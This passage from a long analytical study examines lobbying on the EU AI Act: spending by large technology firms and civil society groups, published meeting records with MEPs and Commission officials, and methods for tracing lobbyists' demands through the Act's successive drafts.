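LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies*, which draws on entries from 2021 to 2023, lists Microsoft at €7 million with 5.8 full-time equivalent lobbyists, Google at €5.5 million with 8.7, and Meta at €8 million with 17.1. While the Act was under negotiation, Microsoft's spending rose by a third and Google's fell slightly.

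Some of this money paid for detailed drafting. During the trilogues, Meta sent member states a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' four-column document. Meta filled the fourth column, meant for the compromise text, with its own suggested wording and justifications for dozens of articles. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the table from the Swedish government and published it in *Byte by byte*, arguing that rights groups could hardly match it with their staff and funding. That seems a fair inference. A national official short of time could have copied a sentence from the fourth column, although the table alone does not show that anyone did.

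Companies can also hire people with government experience. In 2022, Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyFacts, relaunched EU data website, reveals major companies have increased lobby spending* reported that over 70% of Google's and Meta's lobbyists had worked for government. If Logeart is right that personal connections matter more than information, that figure may be more important than any of the budgets.

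### What the industry totals leave out

Journalists and campaigners usually quote the whole industry's lobbying spending. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put it at €97 million a year in 2021 (in the 2021 study), €113 million in 2023 (in *Byte by byte*) and €151 million in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the same figures and calculates a rise of 55.6% over the four years. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* adds that the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 in 2023 to 890 in 2025. The 2021 study counted 1,452 lobbyists, presumably including part-timers, so its figure does not mean that the industry later halved its staff.

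Total spending grew partly because the number of companies and associations counted rose from 612 in 2021 to 733 in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Average spending per registrant also rose, from about €158,000 to about €206,000, or 30%, and some of that must be inflation. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE told The Brussels Times that its own growth came from the digitalisation of European industry. The 2021 study gives this explanation some support, since it had already found energy, finance, defence and transport firms among the lobbyists on digital policy.

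The totals are also conservative estimates. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a summary of the 2025 study, the researchers used the lowest value of each cost band, except in the bottom band, where they assumed €5,000. However, if a company includes its association fees in its lobbying costs and the association then declares its own budget, the total counts some money twice.

Industry spending is also less lopsided between sectors than campaign groups sometimes suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) stated that the digital industry's spending "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector". But Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026) summarises a ranking of 173 large companies and trade associations in which large technology companies spent the most, at €73 million,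 compared with €66.7 million for banks.

The bigger problem for the AI Act is that every figure covers all EU lobbying. Meta's entry lists about 50 laws and initiatives, from the AI Act to batteries, cookies and radio frequencies. For part of the same period, the industry was also fighting over the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms. Nobody can work out the AI Act's share from the register. The Future Society listed little besides AI: the AI Act, a directive on liability for AI, and the code of practice for general-purpose models. Its two full-time equivalents worked almost entirely on AI, so the gap on this one law was probably narrower than the budgets suggest. However, a company could move more people onto the AI Act whenever it became urgent, which a group of four could not do.

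The register also covers only lobbying of the EU's institutions, so a lobbyist who persuades a ministry in Paris or Berlin can change the Council's position with little record in Brussels. Transparency International EU's *Silicon Ireland* found that only eight of the then 28 member states had any law on lobbying and called the EU figures a partial picture. Germany has since opened a register, and Lobbyregister's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2023) shows that Meta declared about €1.28 million for 2022. Lobbyregister's *AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH* (2023) dates AlgorithmWatch's first entry in the same register to February 2022. The lack of national lobbying in the EU register matters a lot for the AI Act because Google and Microsoft sent their position papers directly to national governments during the trilogues, and some of those governments were the strongest opponents of the Parliament's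 text.

Lobbying by foreign states is another gap. *Lobbying in the EU* makes this point about Qatargate, the 2022 corruption scandal, but it applies equally to the US government's legal and quite open efforts to amend the AI Act.

### Sharing work and raising money

Rights groups responded to the difference in size mainly by dividing the work. In 2020 the EDRi network had 44 member organisations with offices in 20 countries, so its own five or six lobbyists could draw on the knowledge of many others, much as Meta could draw on its trade associations. On the AI Act, EDRi and its allies worked in a wider coalition, coordinated by a smaller circle known as the AI core group.

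The arrangement saved money on drafting amendments, the most expensive task. Drafting takes a lawyer, or at least someone who knows how EU legislation fits together, and twenty groups that want the same practice banned need only one good draft. Ki, Long and colleagues (2024), master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, interviewed civil society lobbyists for *Beyond Code* and found that small organisations contributed cases and expertise, on migration for example, while larger ones put them in touch with policymakers. The groups also launched joint letters, petitions and campaigns, such as Reclaim Your Face, which opposed biometric mass surveillance and came out of EDRi's network. Klüver's results on coalitions suggest that working together was sensible.

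Foundations paid for much of this. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, makes grants to civil society groups working on AI in Europe. In autumn 2023 it published *Making the AI Act work*, written for it by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation. Nine organisations that had worked on the Act answered a survey rating their own readiness for the next stage. On coordination, all nine said they were somewhat ready. On skills, one said it was ready, five somewhat ready and three not ready. On funding, four said they were somewhat ready and five not ready.

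Nine answers are too few to generalise from, and the respondents had reason to tell a funder that they were short of money. Their relative ratings are more believable than the absolute ones, since groups that only wanted to seem short of money would have had no reason to rate their coordination above their finances. The report asked funders to commit for at least three years, up to 2026, because the work would shift from persuading legislators to monitoring regulators and bringing court cases, which need different people.

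The coalition's way of working continued after the negotiations. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EDRi describes co-leading a much broader alliance with trade unions and environmental groups against cuts to EU regulation, and hosting a summit of more than 100 delegates.

### What kept groups out

Ki and colleagues investigated why civil society groups took so little part in AI rule-making. They contacted 17 organisations that had worked on the AI Act, the Council of Europe's separate AI convention, or both, and interviewed six of them for 30 to 45 minutes each in spring 2024. The six were two small national groups, three medium-sized ones and the secretariat of a network of equality bodies, which handle discrimination complaints.

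Small civil society groups could not afford to travel to conferences or pay lawyers. One interviewee said that volunteers did a large share of the work, and another contrasted small groups with the governments and technology companies that keep offices in Brussels. EU funding existed, but little of it supported lobbying the EU's own institutions, not everyone knew about it, and competition for it was fierce. Online meetings saved travel costs, but the useful conversations tended to happen informally, in person.

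The interviewees also described a problem particular to AI, which is that engineers who understand these systems are expensive to employ. Groups relied on university academics instead, but they had limited time. A rights group that cannot check a company's claim about what is technically feasible has to leave it unchallenged or argue on other grounds.

Several interviewees also doubted that the official channels had any effect. One said that taking part in consultations could feel like a box-ticking exercise. Informal contact seemed to work better, and parliamentary committees sometimes asked civil society groups for advice.

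Ki and colleagues conclude that the institutions are as much to blame as the technical difficulty, and recommend easier procedures and discussions that non-specialists can follow. Their interviews give at least as much evidence that money is a barrier, and simpler procedures would not provide it. A more basic limit of the study is that its sample includes only organisations that managed to take part in at least one of the two negotiations, so it misses groups that never got that far and presumably faced the highest barriers.

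### Were they under-resourced?

The description "few resources" fits EDRi, though it fits other organisations less well. In 2020, EDRi's declared spending on all its EU lobbying was less than Meta paid a single consultancy, Trilligent, in 2023.

BEUC is a substantial institution that has been in Brussels since 1962. Its income in 2024 was €6.8 million, according to its *Financial Information*, and it had declared more lobbyists than Meta, though companies still outspent it.

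The Future of Life Institute is richer still. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and therefore a weaker source, records a donation of $665.8 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Even allowing for the exchange rate, that is more than five times what the entire digital industry declared for EU lobbying that year. The Institute didn't spend anything like this sum in Brussels, and the same site lists 29 staff worldwide and revenue of $21.3 million in 2024. But lack of money can't have limited it. It hired a professional consultancy, DGA Group. LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA* (2025) shows that the consultancy declared almost 66 full-time equivalents and 38 people with Parliament passes in 2023, though these served all its clients.

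Some of the money moved between safety-focused groups. The Future Society's entry lists five donors who together gave €1.92 million, about 96% of its 2023 budget, including €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations asked for rules on general-purpose AI models, so legislators heard from two groups that shared a source of funds. The Future Society could well have held the same views without the grant, but the grant matters when counting independent supporters of a demand.

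Rights groups face a different criticism, that they are insiders living on public money. The Patriots for Europe Foundation, which is attached to a right-wing European party, argues in *NGOs and Lobbying* that large professional organisations in Brussels dominate consultations, crowd out grassroots groups and lose their independence when the EU funds them, a pattern it calls "elite capture".

The claim about funding is true of BEUC. An EU operating grant supplied 35.2% of its 2024 income and other EU-funded projects 4.5%, together about €2.7 million. Foundations gave 29.9% and member organisations 27.6%. BEUC replies that its members choose the priorities for which it seeks money, that it vets funders, and that it takes no money from companies. The evidence for these safeguards is BEUC's own description. Its conduct is better evidence, because its demands on the AI Act went well beyond what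 the Commission had proposed, so the grant does not seem to have made it agree with the Commission.

The Foundation's own case is evidence against its inference. The European Parliament partly funds the Foundation and helped pay for this study, which still criticises how the EU deals with civil society. The study relies on documents and earlier scholarship, takes its examples from fields such as environmental policy, and doesn't measure whether EU-funded groups ask for different things from others. It does point to a real weakness, which is that an organisation that gets a third of its income from the EU can lose that money when the political majority changes. In June 2025 the Parliament set up a 13-member working group to examine the Commission's grants to non-governmental organisations, and the Foundation warns that the group's vague mandate invites political misuse.

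The Foundation's complaint about crowding out is harder to dismiss. The report for the European AI & Society Fund advised funders to let the organisations "closest to the political dialogue" decide how to allocate resources. Those organisations know best which meetings are worth attending, but they also already have the contacts, so the advice would tend to keep the money where it was. However, Ki and colleagues' interviewees described larger groups helping smaller ones gain access. The same organisation can help some small groups and crowd out others, because it chooses whom to introduce.

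The same organisation can be an insider compared with a migrants' advice centre and an outsider compared with Microsoft. The comparison with Microsoft matters more for judging influence on the AI Act, because the organisation and Microsoft were on opposite sides of the negotiations.

### Who spoke for affected people

The comparison with the advice centre also bears on whether the coalition asked for what affected people would have wanted. Some of its members were well placed to know. The organisations that drafted its joint statement of November 2021 included the European Disability Forum, whose members are organisations of disabled people; PICUM, a network of groups that assist undocumented migrants; and Fair Trials, which works for the rights of people accused of crimes. Of the three, only the Forum can say that the people it speaks for help run it. The other two know their subject from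 helping people, but are not answerable to them.

BEUC bases its claim to represent the public on its members, consumer organisations in 32 countries, which approve its positions. This gives it a real mandate, but only to represent people as customers. That covers a bank customer refused a loan by an AI system, but not an asylum seeker assessed by a border agency or a worker monitored by her employer. EDRi's mandate comes from associations that work mainly on privacy and civil rights online.

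Legislators learned about the experience of people affected by AI systems mostly through cases that specialists had gathered and professional lobbyists had selected. This helped the coalition, because concrete cases are persuasive and somebody has to turn them into amendments. But it left the choice of priorities to people with salaries and offices in Brussels, and nobody had asked benefit claimants which demand the coalition should press in the last week of a negotiation.

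Offering honorariums or vouchers to people who come to give their views would be a cheap part of the remedy. One person interviewed for *Beyond Code* pointed out that there was generally no provision for either. A policy officer at a large company attends a meeting in Brussels on paid time, while a cleaner who wanted to tell the same officials how an algorithm had cut her benefits would have lost a day's wages and paid for her own ticket.

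## Counting meetings with lawmakers

The EU institutions publish records of some of their meetings with lobbyists. During the AI Act negotiations, whether a meeting was published depended mostly on the post of the lawmaker or official who held it. Corporate Europe Observatory used these records to count meetings about AI, and found that business had 56% of the recorded meetings with MEPs up to January 2023 and 86% of those with senior Commission officials in 2023.

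### Which meetings left a record

The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2014/839/EU, Euratom* (2014) made commissioners publish details of their meetings with lobbyists and those of their cabinets, the small teams that advise them. Each entry had to appear within two weeks of the meeting and give the date, place, organisation and subject. *Commission Decision 2014/838/EU, Euratom* (2014) put the same duty on directors-general, who run the Commission's departments.

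The list included only meetings that one side had arranged with the other. It left out chance encounters and meetings with governments, so any talks between the Commission and American officials about the Act don't appear. Officials could also keep a meeting off the list to protect, for example, sensitive commercial information. Entries named the organisation but named its lobbyist only if that person agreed, so the list can't be used to test De Bruycker's idea that access belongs largely to individuals.

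About 400 people had this duty, according to Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*. Directors and heads of unit, one or two levels further down, have had to publish their meetings, with minutes, only since 1 January 2025, under *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024).

Since 2019, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs in the European Parliament have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists on each law. The Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) said only that other members "should" do so. According to Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer* (2024), members could publish the compulsory entries as late as the committee vote, or the plenary vote for meetings held after that.

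The Parliament tightened its rules in September 2023, after the Qatargate corruption scandal. The European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023) records a vote of 505 to 93, with 52 abstentions, and a start date of 1 November. All MEPs now have to publish their meetings, and the adopted text also covers meetings that assistants attend on a member's behalf. Negotiators agreed the AI Act on 9 December, so the wider duty applied for little more than five weeks of a negotiation that lasted over two and a half years.

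| Who held the meeting | Duty to publish during the AI Act negotiations |
|---|---|
| Commissioners, their cabinets, directors-general | Yes, within two weeks |
| Other Commission staff | No |
| Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs | Yes, before the committee or plenary vote |
| Other MEPs, and all MEPs' assistants | Only from 1 November 2023 |
| Council diplomats, national ministers and officials | No EU duty |

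Later figures give some idea of how many meetings went unpublished under the old rules. Transparency International EU counted 5,813 published meetings in the first four months of the present Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period under the previous Commission. In the Parliament, Kergueno counts 63,518 meetings in the 22 months or so up to April 2026, almost as many as the 64,151 in the previous five-year term. Some of the increase may come from more meetings taking place, since lobbying has grown and the pandemic interrupted the earlier term. But the published record for the AI Act years probably contains well under half of the meetings that would appear under today's rules.

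Leaving assistants out of the count matters a great deal. One assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory that successful lobbyists prefer to see assistants, because "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting". The same assistant said that Microsoft, whose office is a hundred metres from the Parliament, meets people there regularly and so already has its contacts when a law like the AI Act arrives. The 2023 reform mentions assistants but not the party groups' political advisers. Managers on the Parliament's staff have had to declare their meetings only since September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025).

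### How the Observatory counted

For the Observatory's February 2023 report, Parltrack, a free database that tracks the Parliament's work, automatically collected records of all 35,287 lobby meetings that MEPs had published by 16 January 2023. The Observatory counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language, or if the entry mentioned the Parliament's special committee on AI. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, public bodies, academia and civil society.

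The second count, in *Byte by byte*, used data collected on 12 October 2023 and covered only that year. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, but didn't give a method or closing date for that count. In the table, "business" means industry plus trade associations, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Count | Meetings | Business | Civil society | Others |
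|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (55.8%) | 130 (12.8%) | 317 (31.3%) |
| MEPs, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 185 (66.8%) | about 10% | about 23% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (86.6%) | 12 (12.4%) | 1 (1.0%) |

The "others" in the first row were 154 meetings with public bodies, 127 with academics and think tanks, and 36 that the Observatory could not classify. MEPs recorded more meetings about AI with public bodies than with civil society groups.

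Searching by keyword picks up meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act, including some from before the Commission proposed it. It also misses meetings on the Act that MEPs listed as "digital policy".

The first count also missed some meetings because MEPs reported them late. Between the two collections, the total on the Parliament's website grew by 16,559, but only 12,924 of the meetings in the second collection took place in 2023. Unless the second collection was more thorough, at least 3,635 older meetings must have appeared on the site after 16 January, about 9% of all meetings from before 2023. If MEPs reported the same share of their AI meetings late, the true figure for the first count would be about 1,100. Some members who had a duty to report did so only after the Observatory contacted them.

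The Observatory is a campaign group, so its figures need checking for bias. The raw entries come from MEPs, and the Observatory put its data online, but it used its own judgement to assign lobbyists to categories. It presumably counted think tanks that take money from technology companies as academia, which would lower the share for business. It also kept public bodies in the total. Without them and the unclassified meetings, business had 565 of 822 meetings, or 69%, a more dramatic figure that the Observatory could have published.

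### Who got the meetings with MEPs

Google had the most meetings in the first count, with 28. BEUC followed with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12, EDRi with 11 and Meta with 10. AlgorithmWatch had nine, as did Bosch, Huawei and DOT Europe, an association of internet companies.

The meeting counts are much closer together than the budgets. Google declared at least 14 times as much lobbying money as EDRi in 2021 but had only two and a half times as many recorded meetings about AI. Business had more meetings overall mainly because so many firms and associations took part, and Ruohonen found much the same when comparing the two sides' total resources. Most of the 551 lobbyists had only one or a few meetings, and Logeart's study of the Commission found no detectable benefit from having one to three.

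Civil society's meetings were concentrated among fewer organisations than business meetings were. BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had 38 of the 130 civil society meetings (29%), while the seven business lobbyists in the top ten had 91 of the 565 business meetings (16%).

No safety-focused group was in the top ten, so none can have had more than eight meetings under a single name by January 2023. But Kergueno points out that MEPs don't always use an organisation's official name, and that Transparency International's EU office is listed under several versions of its name. Unless the Observatory merged all such variants, the figure of 551 lobbyists is too high and some organisations had more meetings than the ranking shows.

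The totals also group all businesses together, although their interests differed. Siemens and Bosch sell machines and appliances and had their own worries about the Act. Small European firms disagreed with large American ones about who should carry the duties for general-purpose AI, so some of the 565 business meetings must have cancelled each other out.

### Which parties met whom

MEPs from the European People's Party and Renew, the Liberal group, accounted for 61% of the industry meetings in the first count and 23% of the civil society meetings. The Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of the industry ones. The Social Democrats' meetings were more evenly split between the two. Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, recorded no meetings about AI, although two of its members were shadow rapporteurs and were required to report their meetings.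 Corporate Europe Observatory called this "highly doubtful".

The centre-right and the Liberals together recorded 23% of the 130 meetings with civil society groups on AI, or only about 30 in more than three years. They recorded between about 240 and 345 with industry, depending on whether the Observatory included trade associations in its industry figure. That is roughly eight to twelve industry meetings for each one with civil society. The Greens and the Left recorded 13% of the industry meetings, or between 51 and 73, about as many as the 60 or so they had with civil society.

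The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left did not have a majority between them, so an amendment from a rights group needed votes from the Liberals or the centre-right, whom civil society groups met least. Many of the groups' other meetings were with people who probably agreed with them already. These meetings can still be useful, for example for passing on draft wording, but they are unlikely to have changed many votes.

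The party figures do not show whether centre-right members turned campaigners down or campaigners did not ask to meet them. The split may also partly reflect reporting habits, since most members could choose whether to publish their meetings. A few meetings with the right person, such as Tudorache, a Liberal and one of the two rapporteurs, could matter more than many others.

### The peak in March 2023

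MEPs recorded 277 meetings in 2023, 225 of them before the Parliament adopted its position in June. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

Also in March, Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The companies with the most to lose evidently reacted quickly, though MEPs may have asked for some of the meetings. The Parliament later chose lighter duties for such systems, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. But Axel Voss, who negotiated for the European People's Party, and others on the right also opposed the proposal. The rapporteurs might have had to soften it to win their votes even if no company had met with MEPs.

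MEPs' entries don't show what anyone said. Freedom of information requests have produced minutes of some Commission meetings, but they do not cover individual members of the Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, did describe her meetings to the Observatory. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that it was doing all it could for safety, and asked for "flexibility". Members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments. Van Sparrentak was a critic of the companies, and her account suggests that they did not persuade her, but the totals count these meetings the same as any other.

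Only 52 of the 277 meetings took place between the June vote and 12 October, when the trilogues were under way. Lobbyists had partly shifted to the Commission, where meetings about AI peaked in June and July. The reporting deadline may also have lowered the count, because the next plenary vote on the Act was not until March 2024 and negotiators could arguably wait until then to publish their meetings from the summer and autumn. The count is therefore least reliable for the trilogues.

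The rise in the business share from 56% to 67% is easier to trust because it is large and fits the arrival of new lobbyists such as OpenAI, which had seven meetings in 2023. Some of the rise may still come from a difference in counting methods. The first count may have included many meetings that the special committee on AI held with academics and officials, and the description of the second count does not mention that committee.

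### 86% or 78%?

Dividing 84 by 97 gives 86.6%. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the November 2023 research rounded this down to 86%, and the MEPs' 66.8% down to 66%. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) repeated the 86% in December. But just before the Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings with corporate interests in 2023 at 78%, without giving counts or mentioning the earlier figure. A press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) misdescribed the number as "78% of senior Commission officials meeting with industry", which would be a share of officials, not meetings.

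The two figures most likely differ because the first stopped in the autumn and the second covered the whole year. That would explain the whole gap only if meetings in the last weeks of 2023 were much more balanced than earlier ones. Even if business had no further meetings, other lobbyists would have needed at least ten more to bring its share down to 78%, after only 13 in all the previous months. If business had 20 more, the others would have needed at least 15. This could have happened, as civil society groups were campaigning hard in the run-up to the December deal. The Observatory may instead have reclassified some meetings, since moving eight of the 97 out of the business category would also give 78%.

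The 86% figure is better documented because its counts are public, though it probably does not cover the whole year. By either figure, business had more than three-quarters of the meetings. Google alone had 10 meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, compared with 12 for all civil society groups together.

### Counts by others

Other organisations count meetings on all subjects, not just AI. The main count is Integrity Watch, a Transparency International EU website that uses the institutions' own data. Transparency International also campaigns on lobbying, but it has less at stake in the AI Act than the Observatory, which openly wanted stricter rules. Transparency International EU's *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* ranks the employers' federation BusinessEurope first, with 129 high-level meetings with the Commission that negotiated the Act, and a European trade union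 organisation second.

Kergueno counts 27,523 meetings under the present Commission from December 2024 to April 2026, 16% of which involved non-governmental organisations. Five hundred organisations account for 47% of all meetings, and 84 of the 100 with the most access represent corporate interests. Integrity Watch counts a meeting once for each organisation that attends, so a joint visit by five campaign groups counts as five meetings.

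Civil society had 12% of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023, only a little below its usual share. Companies and trade associations had 87%, compared with 69% of meetings with Commissioners' offices on all subjects, according to the Good Lobby. These comparisons are rough because the periods and the rules differ. Academics had only one of the 97 AI meetings, which is the most striking result because universities study the technology.

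Researchers can't easily use Integrity Watch to count meetings on the AI Act alone. The Commission stopped labelling its meetings by topic in 2024, so researchers have to search the subject lines for keywords, as the Observatory did.

### Ministers and diplomats

Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. An EU official told Corporate Europe Observatory, on condition of anonymity, that the EU cannot make rules on this because such contacts fall within national sovereignty. The French and Czech missions, which chaired the Council's talks on the Act in 2022, did not reply to the Observatory's questions.

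Lobbyists did contact governments. Minutes from October 2021 show that Facebook told the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, that it was discussing the AI Act with member states. The Observatory states that business lobbies outnumber trade unions and non-governmental organisations in the Council by thirteen to one, but the ratio is not specific to AI. Civil society lobbyists told the Observatory that the Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council. Civil society groups' contacts with governments are as poorly documented as those of companies, so nobody can compare the two.

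National sources document some of the meetings held near the end of the negotiations. Between June and November 2023, representatives of the German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In August, the company's founder was a guest at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a dinner for the founders of two French start-ups, Mistral AI and Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a policy based on it the next.

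None of this appears in the Brussels counts, yet the Observatory believes that Mistral, which had 22 employees, and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" on the rules for general-purpose AI. If the Observatory is right, a ranking by recorded meetings would put two of the most influential lobbyists of 2023 far below Google.

The evidence that the two companies changed their governments' minds is suggestive at best. A founder has reason to boast about influencing a president. Germany's economy ministry was already interested in AI before its 12 meetings with Aleph Alpha began. In April 2023, an internal memo recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because AI was getting so much media attention. Ministers who wanted a German AI champion had reason to invite Aleph Alpha anyway, and the list of meetings would look the same if they had already made up their minds.

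## Matching demands to successive versions of the text

Records of meetings leave out what anyone asked for, so they cannot settle whether Aleph Alpha changed the German government's mind. A researcher can learn more by comparing a lobbyist's written demands with what negotiators wrote afterwards and checking whether the text moved closer to the demands. The AI Act suits this method because its four versions are public and dated.

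### The procedure

The first step is to list what a group asked for and when. A demand is useful if it is specific enough that the law could fail to meet it, such as "accessibility rules for all AI systems". "Trustworthy AI" is too vague because any outcome could satisfy it.

The dates matter because lobbyists also change their demands to fit the drafts. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent member states an updated paper asking the negotiators to regulate only the most capable class of foundation models. The negotiators were already discussing a top tier for such models, but this became public only on 17 October, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. The paper would closely match a later draft, even though Microsoft may have been responding to the talks rather than influencing them. Comparisons with the drafts should therefore use the earliest version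 of a demand.

The next step is to copy out the relevant wording from all four versions. Single verbs matter, since "shall" creates a duty and "should" only recommends something. For long texts, software can find the changes. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents DocuToads, a program that calculates the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into another. The paper compares the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the final text of 20 EU laws (60 pairs in all) and checks the results against amendments that other researchers had counted by hand. Such a count can show which institution's draft the final law resembles more, but not which edits matter, because replacing "shall" with "should" changes only one word.

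The next step is to find out who opposed the demand. If nobody did, a little lobbying may have been enough, or the clause might have gone in without any. After that, researchers can search the amendments for phrases from the group's papers, as LobbyPlag did for the GDPR. A shared phrase is weak evidence if the group and the legislators could both have taken it from a treaty or an older law.

Finally, give the result one of three grades:

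- **No change:** the final wording is no closer to the demand than the Commission's proposal was.
- **Shared cause:** the text moved towards the demand, but something else would probably have moved it anyway, such as a scandal, an existing law or a government with the same wish.
- **Probable influence:** the demand came first, copied wording or testimony connects it to the change, and the rival explanations account for less.

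The GDPR shows why the middle grade is necessary. Rossi argues in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* that corporations were shaping the law until the revelations reversed the direction of debate in the Parliament, and that privacy advocates then got their preferences into the text.

The highest grade is "probable" because negotiators' reasons are mostly hidden. Research on American rule-making also suggests caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that used software to compare public comments with final rules, and reports that they found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained.

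### Why drafting capacity matters

Meta's 134-page table suits this method unusually well because a researcher could compare its column of suggested wording with the final law row by row. The Observatory published the table in November 2023, before there was a final law to compare it with.

The table also shows that money buys drafting work at this stage. A negotiator who likes a campaigner's idea still has to turn it into a clause that fits the definitions, cross-references and the rest of the article. Meta had already done this drafting, while most non-profit groups can do it for only a handful of articles.

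Counting copied phrases favours organisations that submit finished clauses, because software can later find their wording in the text. It will underrate a migrants' group that persuades a legislator with a well-chosen case but supplies no wording to copy.

Good drafting does not guarantee success, however. Google, Microsoft and Meta all asked negotiators to drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the final Act still has copyright rules for general-purpose models. A small group can also choose its clauses carefully. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (November 2021), the European Disability Forum said it would suggest amendments on points that particularly matter to disabled people and support its partners on wider matters such as governance.

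### What organisations wanted in 2020

The first large set of dated demands comes from the public consultation on the Commission's white paper, which ran from February to June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 replies, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity. They used two groups of six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. One group measured concern about AI, for example about safety or discrimination, and the other measured how important respondents considered various mandatory requirements. The table gives the average scores that their statistical model estimated.

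| Type of organisation | Replies | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but the gap in support for mandatory rules was only about half a point, and support in every group was near the top of the scale. Technology companies' support did not differ detectably from that of other businesses (4.06 against 4.22). Business support fell from about 4.4 in countries with the least developed commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the most developed. This pattern fits the resistance from France and Germany three years later, though replies from 2020 cannot explain that resistance.

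Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences and make no claim about influence, but their scores give reason for caution when grading success. The Commission asked about training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness, human oversight and liability. All but liability became duties for high-risk systems, and both companies and campaigners had rated such duties as important. Neither side can claim these duties as a victory over the other, and the Commission had raised them itself.

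The real disagreements were in the written comments. PICUM, the migrants' network, wanted a trusted outside body to check compliance, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted to avoid burdensome requirements. Specific demands like these are the ones worth tracing through the drafts.

Two master's students tried to trace these demands by computer. At Lund University, Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, analysed the consultation and found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups had more success than anticipated. Like Klüver, he treats information as the key resource. He prefers software to interviews because lobbyists and officials might bias the result, but choosing which texts and words to compare can also introduce bias. Loehr finished in mid-2022, before the Council or the Parliament had adopted a position, so his result does not show how successful the groups were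 in shaping the final law.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake 2026, Leiden University) covers the whole period from the white paper to the final Act. Lake took 326 of the 440 position papers from the 2020 consultation and wrote rules that assigned their sentences to themes such as fundamental rights, transparency or regulatory burden. About 9% of the sentences matched a theme. An algorithm then grouped papers with similar emphases into six clusters. Non-governmental organisations wrote 43.5% of the papers in the rights cluster, and companies and their associations wrote about 70% of those in the industry cluster, but every cluster had a mix of authors.

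Lake then measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes resembled that of the white paper and that of the final Act. The match generally weakened from the first text to the second. It weakened least for the cluster concerned with oversight and technical standards, more for the rights cluster, and most for the industry and innovation clusters. Lake concludes that ideas survive lawmaking if lawyers can turn them into enforceable duties, whoever proposed them, while broad talk of innovation or ethics drops out.

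This is plausible and supports the advice to draft clauses, but it is not evidence that industry lost. Lake counted themes, not positions, so a company asking for less oversight and a union asking for more can both count towards oversight. Short clauses can also have large effects. The high-risk exemption in Article 6(3) changes how many companies have to comply, yet it barely alters the share of the Act devoted to any theme. Lake says that his results do not prove influence, and he suggests process tracing to test the explanation. He also compared only the first and last documents, so he cannot show whether the filtering happened in the Commission, the Parliament or the trilogues.

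### Which institution made the change

In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2024; journal version 2025) used process tracing to follow fundamental rights through the legislative process. She finds that the trilogues were the pivotal stage. The Parliament added safeguards there, except on law enforcement, migration and national security, where the Council had the most influence. She attributes the Council's influence to governments' reluctance to hand over powers in areas they regard as central to the nation.

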